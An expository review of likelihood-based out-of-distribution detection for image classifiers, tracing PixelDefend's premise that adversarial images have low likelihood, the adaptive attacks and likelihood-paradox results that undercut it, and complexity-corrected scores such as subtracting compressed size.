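# Likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection and the premise of PixelDefend

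## 2017: PixelDefend's assumption and the evidence for it

Likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. An image classifier that is accurate on pictures similar to those it was trained on may be inaccurate on others. The method adds a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training pictures. This model gives each new picture a likelihood, which is its probability (or, for some kinds of model, its probability density) under the learned distribution. If the likelihood is very low, the picture is presumably unlike the training data and the classifier's answer is probably unreliable. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) proposed screening a neural network's inputs this way and tested the idea on monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

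In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to adversarial examples, a much subtler kind of foreign input. They argued that one could use likelihood both to detect such inputs and to repair them.

### Foreign inputs, adversarial inputs and how to score a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Classifiers often fail on such inputs without any sign that they have failed. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which assigned a probability of 91% to the digit it chose.

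An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags those whose score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5; below 0.5, the detector tends to give in-distribution inputs the more suspicious scores. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the best possible score is the input's density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. A detector that uses only the likelihood leaves out the OOD density.

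Adversarial examples look like ordinary images to people. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify images by adding barely perceptible changes chosen to maximise its prediction error. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, a picture of a panda that still looks like the same panda to a person after the change but that the network no longer labels as a panda. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the dataset, which suggested that something about these images did not depend on the particular classifier.

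### How PixelCNN assigns a likelihood

To measure likelihood, Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a network introduced by van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). It treats an image as a long sequence of numbers, starting at the top left and going row by row. Each pixel contributes three of them, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. For every position the network outputs 256 probabilities, one for each possible value, given all the values that came before; masks inside the network hide the values still to come. The likelihood of the whole image is the product of the probabilities of the values that actually occur:

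p(X) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Most of the experiments concern CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among them dogs, horses and trucks. One such image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a product of 3,072 fractions is too small a number to handle comfortably. Researchers therefore report bits per dimension (BPD):

BPD(X) = −log₂ p(X) / 3,072

A lower BPD means a more likely image. It is also roughly the number of bits that a compression program built on the model would use for each colour value. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 values scores 8.00, while van den Oord and colleagues got 3.14 with PixelCNN on the CIFAR-10 test images. A score of 3 means that the model assigned the actual colour values a geometric mean probability of one in eight.

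Because BPD divides by 3,072, a small difference in BPD is a large difference in probability. A difference of 0.01 BPD comes to about 31 bits over the whole image, a factor of 1.8 billion in probability. Song and colleagues report that adversarial images typically have likelihoods "several orders of magnitude" lower than clean ones, but this gap may be very small in BPD.

### The hypothesis and the rank test

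Song and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial images, however close they are to clean ones, lie mostly where the training distribution has low probability, and that they fool classifiers mainly because of covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between an input and its label stays the same. The appearance of entirely new classes is called semantic shift. Song and colleagues compare the situation to training a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and testing it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The labels mean the same thing in both sets, but the digits in SVHN look different from those the classifier was trained on.

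The hypothesis would explain why adversarial images transfer from one classifier to another. Classifiers trained on the same data lack training examples from the same regions, so they should all be unreliable there. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) had offered another explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They attributed the weakness to networks' largely linear response to their inputs, which would also explain the transfer and does not require the images to be improbable.

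PixelDefend trained PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images only, then perturbed test images in five ways, changing each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 3%. The mildest method was random noise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller ones. DeepFool looks for the nearest point across the classifier's decision boundary, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. The classifier was a ResNet, a standard deep image network, with 92% accuracy on clean test images. Noise reduced its accuracy to 87%, FGSM to 15%, DeepFool to 6%, and BIM and CW to zero. All five methods also systematically lowered the images' likelihood under PixelCNN, though its training included no information about the attacks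 or the ResNet.

To turn this into a detector, Song and colleagues rank a new image among the training images. Let N be the number of training images and T the number of them that are no more likely than the new image. Then

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If only four of 999 training images have a likelihood as low as the new image's, then T = 4 and p = 5/1,000 = 0.005, which is suspicious. If 499 do, then p = 0.5, and the new image is unremarkable. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the lowest possible p is 1/50,001, or about 0.00002.

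An image from the training distribution should be equally likely to land at any rank, so the p-values of clean images should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Strictly, this holds only if PixelCNN scores training images and new ones alike, and models usually assign higher likelihoods to images they were trained on. Van den Oord and colleagues' PixelCNN, for example, scored 3.08 BPD on its training images against 3.14 on the test set. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the p-values of clean test images were nevertheless almost uniform, but those of the perturbed images were not. The departure from uniformity was clearest for noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes, but it was also marked for DeepFool and CW.

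One in every 200 genuine images will still get a p-value of 0.005 or less. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes outliers from distribution shift, since an outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution itself.

The test is also one-sided. Song and colleagues test the hypothesis that the new image comes from the training distribution against the alternative that it comes from any other, but the test can detect a different distribution only if its images tend to rank low in likelihood. In the example, an image more likely than all 999 training images has T = 999 and p = 1, the least suspicious result possible.

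### Purification

Detection leaves the user without an answer, so the authors went on to repair the images. Purification means changing an input slightly to make it more probable under the generative model before the classifier sees it. In PixelDefend the aim is to find the image X* that

maximises p(X*), with no colour value further than ε from its value in X.

The limit ε keeps the repair too small to change what the picture shows. Song and colleagues set it at 16 for CIFAR-10, deliberately larger than the perturbation they expected. Each of the image's 3,072 values then has up to 33 candidates, which gives too many combinations to search them all. A standard gradient-based optimiser did not help either, because from most random starting points it ended at images with lower probability than the adversarial ones.

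PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy procedure, which resembles generating an image from PixelCNN under a constraint. It goes through the image in the usual order. If the current colour value is 120, the new value must lie between 104 and 136. The algorithm takes PixelCNN's 256 probabilities, picks the most probable value within that range, say 109, and replaces 120 with it. The next prediction is then based partly on 109 instead of 120. Because the algorithm picks each value without accounting for its effect on later ones, the result need not be the most probable image in the permitted range, and the purified images remained somewhat less likely than clean ones. Purification still raised their likelihood considerably, and for DeepFool and CW the rank test could then barely tell them from ordinary images. The procedure handled 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card.

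Purification can also damage clean images. PixelDefend notes that a large enough ε would turn every input into the single most probable image. Its adaptive variant therefore leaves an image unchanged if it is already likely enough. The paper states this rule backwards, setting ε to zero for images whose probability is *below* a threshold, but the appendix makes the intended direction clear. The CIFAR-10 threshold given there is 3.2 BPD, against a mean of 3.0 for clean test images, so the algorithm purifies images above 3.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. The authors chose the threshold with knowledge of the attacks, and they concede that this variant is no longer strictly independent of the attack.

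### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in per cent at perturbation size 8. Adversarial training, the main competing defense, adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training data. The last column gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

| Defence | Clean | Noise | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 87 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
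| Adversarial training (FGSM) | 91 | 88 | 91 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training (BIM) | 87 | 87 | 52 | 32 | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| PixelDefend | 85 | 83 | 46 | 46 | 80 | 78 | 46 |
| Adversarial training (FGSM) and adaptive PixelDefend | 90 | 87 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 80 | 70 |

Under the strongest attack, PixelDefend with an ordinary ResNet kept 46% accuracy, compared with 32% for the best earlier defence, but it lost seven points on clean images. FGSM adversarial training alone collapsed under three of the attacks, but combining it with PixelDefend raised accuracy to 70%, with only one point of that coming from the adaptive rule. The paper conjectures that purified images are still imperfect and that an adversarially trained network tolerates the remaining flaws. With perturbations twice as large, the combination kept 56% accuracy, compared with 6% for the best alternative.

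All five methods, however, attack only the classifier, with an attacker who knows its weights but ignores the purification step. Song and colleagues did try to attack the whole system by writing out the purification as one very deep network and running BIM through it. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours on a hundred images, the attack returned the originals. They also argued that the same change would seldom fool both PixelCNN and the classifier, because the two were trained separately. They released their code and invited others to attack the system, and an attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon reduced the 46% sharply.

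### Two warnings from the authors

Song and colleagues note in their conclusion that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", meaning that perturbations are easy to detect when they lower an image's probability but not when they raise it. They present this as an interesting fact, but it limits the whole approach. Their own purification raises an image's probability, so it can move a colour value by 16 steps, twice the attacker's limit, with little effect on the rank test. This change is benign, but the p-value does not depend on whether it is. The same problem applies to OOD inputs in general. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reported that models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images.

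The random noise results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis itself, because they show that low likelihood is not enough to cause errors. Of the 10,000 clean test images, 175 had a BPD above 4.5. Adding random noise of size 8 raised that number to 9,874. By PixelCNN's measure, nearly all the noisy images lay far outside the training distribution, but the ResNet classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. Even if it was right on all 126 of the remaining noisy images, it must have classified at least about 8,600 of the 9,874 low-likelihood ones correctly.

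PixelDefend replies in an appendix that this robustness comes from the classifier's inductive bias, the built-in tendencies that determine how it generalizes to new inputs. The training data do not guarantee it. To prove this, the paper constructs a classifier that copies the ResNet for images below 4.5 BPD and answers at random for all others. By the paper's calculation, this classifier would get about 90.6% of clean test images right, nearly as many as the original, but only 11.0% of the noisy ones.

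This argument shows that a classifier can be accurate on clean images and fail completely on improbable ones. But nobody would build such a classifier, and the ones people do build handle noise well and fail on adversarial perturbations of the same maximum size. If both kinds of image are improbable, their improbability cannot explain the difference. The explanation has to include the direction of the perturbation, which the attacker chose using the classifier, so a PixelCNN likelihood is not enough because it contains no information about the classifier.

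## 2018: Inputs that should have scored low but scored high

The attacks in Song and colleagues' detection experiments targeted only the classifier, and the resulting images happened to score low under PixelCNN. This left open whether adversarial images have to be improbable or whether nobody had yet tried to make probable ones. Early in 2018, researchers showed that adversarial images could score high. Later that year, another group found high likelihoods for ordinary pictures from an unrelated dataset.

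### Adversarial images with high likelihood

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested the premise in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They took a PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 BPD on the CIFAR-10 test images and set a threshold of 4.68 BPD, which about 1% of genuine images exceed. They then made adversarial images with a standard attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 and did not try to evade the detector. The threshold caught 99.7% of these images, so Song and colleagues' observation held up well for ordinary attacks.

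In the next experiment, the attacker knew about the detector and, within the same limit of 8, searched for images that both fooled the classifier and had a high likelihood under PixelCNN. The same threshold caught 0% of these images, which scored as more likely than the photographs they came from.

This result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that adversarial images lie mostly in regions of low probability. Some images very close to a typical photograph fool the classifier, yet PixelCNN assigns them a higher likelihood than the photograph. The low likelihood of ordinary adversarial images seems to be a side effect of how the usual attacks search for them. PixelCNN only estimates the training distribution, so the new images might still be improbable under the true distribution. The experiment cannot rule this out, but a detector can use only the estimate.

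The result also undercuts Song and colleagues' argument that the same change would seldom fool two separately trained models. If the directions that raise likelihood are unrelated to those that cause classification errors, an attacker can move along one with little effect on progress along the other, and an image with 3,072 values has enough dimensions for both. The attacker would have difficulty only if the directions were opposed.

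The rank test doesn't protect against an adversarial image that is more likely than its original. Such an image ranks at least as high among the training images, so its p-value is at least as large. PixelDefend's adaptive variant would do even worse if the image scored below 3.2 BPD, because it would pass the image to the classifier without repairing it.

### Attacks on purification

Song and colleagues' own attack on the full system had failed because the gradients vanished. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats this as a common fault in evaluations, since a defence can deprive attackers of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven, including PixelDefend, relied on this effect. It recommends testing every defence with an adaptive attack,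 designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it.

To attack PixelDefend, the paper replaced the missing gradients with an approximation, and accuracy with an ordinary classifier fell from the claimed 46% to 9%. PixelDefend also added no robustness to a classifier with strong adversarial training, although Song and colleagues had got their best results by combining PixelDefend with adversarial training. The attack used PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, because a trained copy was available.

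Uesato and colleagues estimated from the system's outputs how small changes to the image would affect the result, without computing gradients. This attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%. They had built their own version of the defence, which may explain why it started much higher than 46%. They acknowledge that the exact numbers could depend on the implementation. Their version improved the image by following PixelCNN's gradient, which Song and colleagues had tried without success. This worked once the model described each colour value with a smooth distribution instead of 256 separate probabilities.

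Any single attack gives only an upper limit on a defence's worst-case accuracy, since a better attack may find more errors. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the measured risk and the true worst case "obscurity", and for PixelDefend they put it at more than 65 percentage points. Their adversarially trained network did much better in the same tests. It kept 47% accuracy under a gradient-based attack, and on only 0.2% of images did that attack fail and the gradient-free one succeed.

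Purification can fail even when it works as designed. Defense-GAN, a related defence, replaces each input with a similar image that a generative network can produce. *Obfuscated Gradients* found adversarial handwritten digits among the images the network could produce, and a perfect version of the defence would return these unchanged. The actual replacement process was imperfect, which helped the defender, and a practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

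Researchers have since revived purification using diffusion models. DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*) adds enough noise to an image to mask an adversarial perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. It kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a strong standard attack. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) attributes such results to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each adversarial image only once, even though purification is random and an attacker can resubmit the same image. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists DiffPure's accuracy as 51% under one adaptive attack, and a variant's as 0% under a DiffBreak attack that makes smoother changes to the image. TARO's own purifier, which uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations, kept 90% accuracy against the DiffBreak attack in a test on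 64 images.

### Unrelated pictures with high likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues examined foreign inputs that nobody had optimised to get past a detector, which should be easier to catch. They trained generative models on one set of pictures and measured the likelihood of another, expecting the second set to score lower.

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible function f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z. Training adjusts f so that these lists look like draws from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). The density of an image then follows from

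log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the simple distribution. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. The result is a density rather than a probability, but it converts to BPD in the same way.

The table gives average BPD for the two main experiments. FashionMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits.

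| Glow trained on | Its training images | Test images from the same set | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles, assigned much higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. The difference was 1.075 bits per dimension (BPD), or about 3,300 bits per image, which is a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴ in density. The gap between CIFAR-10's training and test images was about 240 bits. With a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, MNIST images scored about 880 bits higher than FashionMNIST test images, though each image has only 784 values.

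This result is called the likelihood paradox. The histograms show SVHN's whole distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not have produced it. A detector that flagged low-likelihood images would do worse than guessing on this pair of datasets, with an AUROC below 0.5.

A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CelebA images. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photo collection, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two. Nalisnick and colleagues note that Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang had independently found the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result with Glow.

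Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in models other than flows. They repeated the two main experiments with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates images from a compressed code and whose likelihood researchers can only approximate. Both models also assigned higher likelihoods to images from the dataset they had not been trained on. The PixelCNN result matters most here because PixelDefend uses that kind of model.

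The paradox occurs in only one direction for each pair of datasets. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST assigns lower likelihood to FashionMNIST than to MNIST. A researcher who tested only those two cases would conclude that likelihood detects out-of-distribution inputs well.

Random noise averaged 15.773 BPD under the CIFAR-10 Glow, far worse than the 8 BPD of a model that treats all colour values as equally probable, so Glow does firmly reject some foreign inputs. But a plain grey square scored 0.589 BPD, which makes it about 8,800 bits more likely than the average CIFAR-10 test image, despite looking little like one. This lends some support to Song and colleagues' worry that unlimited purification would turn every picture into the single most probable one. If PixelCNN behaves like Glow here, that picture may be nearly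 blank.

Nalisnick and colleagues also checked whether the paradox came from a quirk of training. They trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, since averaging several classifiers is known to reduce overconfidence on unusual inputs. The likelihood histograms barely changed. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

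### Why a narrower dataset can score higher

Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's likelihood into its two terms. The term for z was slightly lower for SVHN, roughly as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. To test whether the volume term was responsible, they built a constant-volume Glow, in which that term is the same for every image. SVHN still received the higher likelihoods.

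Their explanation for this simpler model is based on variance, which a single Gaussian can illustrate. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each of 3,072 independent values. Its log-density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so foreign data with the same mean but a variance of only 0.25 stay nearer the peak and score higher. The average advantage is ½ × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375 natural-log units per value, or about 1,660 bits over the whole image. The foreign data have this advantage even though the model describes its training data perfectly.

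To apply this to Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around a point x₀. Averaging over the foreign distribution q and the training distribution p*, then subtracting, gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ g · (μ_q − μ_p*) + ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Here g is the slope of the log-likelihood at x₀, and H is its matrix of second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The μs are the means of the two distributions, and the Σs are their covariances, which describe their spread. If the means are equal, the first term is zero and only curvature and spread matter. Then, where the log-likelihood curves downwards, as it does around a peak, the less spread-out dataset has the higher average log-likelihood.

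The variances of the two datasets, summed over all 1,024 pixel positions on a 0–1 colour scale, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three colour channels and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. For the constant-volume Glow the formula then reduces to

SVHN's advantage ≈ (1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the simple distribution and the αs depend on the network's weights. Because the αs are squared, the result cannot be negative whatever the weights are. This would explain why five separately trained networks all favoured SVHN, and why more training did not close the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues sum up the relationship by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance.

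The account also fits the ImageNet results. ImageNet has the largest variance of the colour datasets, and a Glow model trained on it gave higher likelihoods to both CIFAR sets and SVHN than to ImageNet itself. SVHN, which has the smallest variance, scored highest. The account also explains the asymmetry, since a model trained on a lower-variance dataset should give lower likelihoods to a higher-variance one. Nalisnick and colleagues tested the account by moving the colour values of images towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihoods of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose. But greying also makes images simpler, so this test cannot separate the effect of low variance from that of low complexity, which later work proposed as the cause.

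The derivation has serious limits, and the researchers who proposed it call the approximation crude. It assumes that the datasets have equal means, which is only roughly true. The average colour values of SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by up to nearly 38 steps out of 255, depending on the position in the image. The derivation also relies on a quadratic approximation around the average image, which is accurate only near that image, and real photographs lie far from it. Finally, it treats the values in an image as uncorrelated, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike and a generative model gets much of its predictive power from that similarity.

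Most importantly, the final formula covers only constant-volume flows. The 3.464 and 2.389 BPD in the table come from the ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image, so the formula does not apply to them. It does not apply to PixelCNN or the VAE either. The variance argument proves that a reasonable density model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to data like its training set, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why all these models do.

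### Consequences for PixelDefend

PixelDefend's rank test gives p = 1, its least suspicious result, to any image more likely than all the training images. The grey square would probably get that result if PixelCNN scores it much as Glow does. Images of house numbers might not outrank every training image, but as a group they would rank high, so few would get p-values small enough to be flagged. If p-values are uniform for genuine images, values very close to 1 are as rare among them as values very close to 0, but the test flags only the small ones.

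Nalisnick and colleagues neither tested PixelDefend nor cited it. Their results challenge its general premise that inputs from outside the training distribution have low likelihood, but do not contradict its measurements on perturbed images. Song and colleagues compared photographs with slightly altered copies that kept almost the same subject, colours and overall contrast, so the perturbation accounted for the drop in likelihood. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in all of those respects, and any of these differences can change the likelihood by far more than a perturbation does.

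## From 2019: Image complexity as a common cause, and scores that correct for it

The 2018 experiments did not establish why house numbers score higher than CIFAR-10 photographs. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, proposed that likelihood depends mostly on an image's complexity, with simple images scoring high and complex ones low, almost regardless of subject. Complexity may also explain why PixelDefend's perturbed images scored low, although the evidence is indirect.

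### Likelihood and compressed size

Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of images from eleven other datasets. Under Glow, images of a single colour scored highest, followed by Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST and FashionMNIST, which all have large areas of black background. Random noise scored lowest, and traffic sign photographs and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) scored just above it.

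They varied complexity under controlled conditions by dividing images of random noise into square blocks and giving every pixel in a block the block's average colour. The blocks were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and at 32 the whole image had one colour. Under both models, the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. None of these images contains an object, so what they depict cannot have caused the rise.

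But averaging noise also moves its colours towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, and Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed low variance as the cause. The single-colour dataset helps separate the two explanations. Each of its images has a random colour, so on a 0–1 scale the variance at each pixel position is 1/12, or about 85 summed over 1,024 positions. The sums for CIFAR-10's colour channels are 59 to 68. If the variance explanation applied to these models, single-colour images should score lower than CIFAR-10, but they scored highest of all.

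An ideal measure of an image's complexity would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No algorithm can calculate this in general, but the size of a losslessly compressed file gives an upper limit. Serrà and colleagues used three compressors (PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF) and pooled the images from all their datasets. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for the models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for those trained on FashionMNIST.

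A strong correlation between compressed size and likelihood is easier to obtain when the pool of images runs from blank squares to pure noise, and it can break down within a narrower group. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) found that single-colour images all compress to nearly the same size, but their log-likelihoods under PixelCNN++ ranged from about −20,000 to 0, depending on the colour. Images with repeating colour patterns varied a hundredfold in compressed size but little in likelihood.

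Compressed size performs almost the same as likelihood as a detector on the most extreme datasets. With PixelCNN++ likelihoods, Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000 for noise, 0.083 for SVHN and 0.006 for single-colour images. Treating larger compressed files as more suspicious gave 1.000, 0.077 and 0.000, without any training on CIFAR-10. The likelihood contains some further information, since its AUROC on traffic signs was 0.599, compared with 0.357 for compressed size.

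### One explanation for both earlier results

SVHN images mostly show plain digits on fairly plain backgrounds, so they compress well and receive high likelihoods. An adversarial perturbation usually changes many colour values by small, irregular amounts, adding fine detail that is hard to predict from neighbouring pixels, so the likelihood should fall. On this account, image complexity caused both PixelDefend's success and the SVHN failure, and neither result required the model to detect that an image came from outside the training distribution.

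This joint explanation is an inference, because Serrà and colleagues did not test adversarial images and Song and colleagues did not measure compressed sizes. The closest controlled evidence on photographs comes from *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024), which added random rather than adversarial noise to some CIFAR-10 images and averaged others over blocks. In five kinds of flow, the noise moved images away from the centre of the simple distribution, where density is highest, and averaging moved them towards it.

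Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, measured the compressed size of adversarial images. Their clean CIFAR-10 images averaged 741.4 bytes after compression. FGSM raised this to 872.4 bytes, an increase of 18%, but DeepFool raised it only to 743.0 and CW to 741.6. This is consistent with PixelDefend's rank test, which also found FGSM images easier to detect than DeepFool and CW images. However, the compression was lossy, so it may have discarded some of the detail the attacks added, and the experiment did not include PixelCNN likelihoods. A direct test would measure compressed size and likelihood on the same adversarial images.

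The explanation would also account for the ResNet's high accuracy on noisy images that scored low under PixelCNN. Noise is hard to predict but rarely changes the features the classifier uses. Uesato and colleagues' attacker would have needed a perturbation that changed those features without making the pixels harder to predict.

### Why smooth images are easy to predict

PixelCNN++ predicts each colour value with a mixture of bell-shaped curves along the colour scale. The likelihood is high when the prediction is accurate and confident, meaning that a curve peaks near the actual value and is narrow. Umapathi and colleagues measured these two factors separately in a model trained on CIFAR-10. The model predicted the colour values of SVHN images more accurately and more confidently than those of CIFAR-10 test images.

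A likely reason is that most pixels in a smooth image resemble their neighbours. A model can learn this from photographs of animals and vehicles and apply it equally well to a house number. To test how much the model depended on such local information, Umapathi and colleagues removed the network's innermost layers, which combine information from distant parts of the image. SVHN's likelihoods hardly changed, while those of CIFAR-10 images changed noticeably. The model had therefore learned something about the larger structure of its training images, but this contributed too little to the likelihood to outweigh how easily it could predict SVHN pixels from their neighbours.

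Flows have a similar bias. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson studied RealNVP, a predecessor of Glow, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). Each RealNVP layer leaves some pixels unchanged, for example in a checkerboard pattern, and uses them to predict the others. If the prediction is good, the layer can subtract it and greatly stretch the small remainder. The stretching increases the volume term, but the result stays near the centre of the simple distribution, so the image gets a high likelihood. A flow trained on clothing could predict pixels in MNIST digits well because it relied on neighbouring pixels.

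Kirichenko and colleagues also succeeded in training flows explicitly to give high likelihood to one dataset and low likelihood to another. Flows can therefore separate the datasets by likelihood, but ordinary maximum-likelihood training does not produce this separation.

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that the choice of training data can make little difference to how a model ranks images by likelihood. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the much broader 80 Million Tiny Images, and the rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair of models. Even Glow models that processed only 8 × 8 pixel patches gave likelihoods that correlated above 0.95 with those of the full models.

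They also mixed pairs of pictures, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and the phases, which largely determine the recognisable shapes, from the other. The mixture's likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the one that supplied the phases.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which work on local neighbourhoods, with layers that connect all the pixels. The new model fitted its training data, FashionMNIST, much worse, at 4.8 BPD instead of 2.9, but it was better at detecting MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.15.

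### Subtracting the compressed size

If complexity distorts the likelihood, an obvious remedy is to subtract it. Serrà and colleagues define the score

S(x) = BPD(x) − L(x)

where L is the size of the compressed image in bits per colour value. A higher S is more suspicious.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph scores 3.0 BPD and compresses to 4.5 bits per value, so S = −1.5. A house number scores 2.0 BPD and compresses to 2.8 bits per value, so S = −0.8. The house number is less suspicious by likelihood alone but more suspicious by S, because the trained model uses only 0.8 fewer bits per value than the compressor on the house number, compared with 1.5 fewer on the photograph.

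S is also a likelihood ratio. One can treat the compressor as a general-purpose generative model that assigns an image the probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits. S is then the logarithm of the ratio of the compressor's probability to the trained model's, divided by the number of colour values. This resembles the ideal score that Paplhám and colleagues describe, with the compressor in place of the unknown OOD density. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) interprets the compressed length as an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity and cites the success of S as support for its own definition of realism, which has the same form as S.

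The table gives AUROCs for PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

| Foreign images | Likelihood alone | S |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The largest gains are on simple images, as the complexity account predicts. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's in style, S is barely better than guessing, and on TinyImageNet it does worse than likelihood alone. Both datasets share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so they are not entirely out of distribution, but this overlap cannot explain why the correction made TinyImageNet harder to detect.

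Serrà and colleagues compared the foreign images with CIFAR-10's training images instead of its test images. With Glow, this makes S look better than it is, because S separates CIFAR-10's own test images from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would be ideal. With PixelCNN++ that AUROC was 0.514, so the effect on the table should be small. Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the SVHN test with PixelCNN++, held-out images and PNG compression, and got 0.823. Serrà and colleagues got 0.787 with PNG, which suggests that the compressor accounts for most of the gap between 0.823 and 0.929. The compressor mattered even more for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, where S reached 0.967 with FLIF but only 0.687 with JPEG2000.

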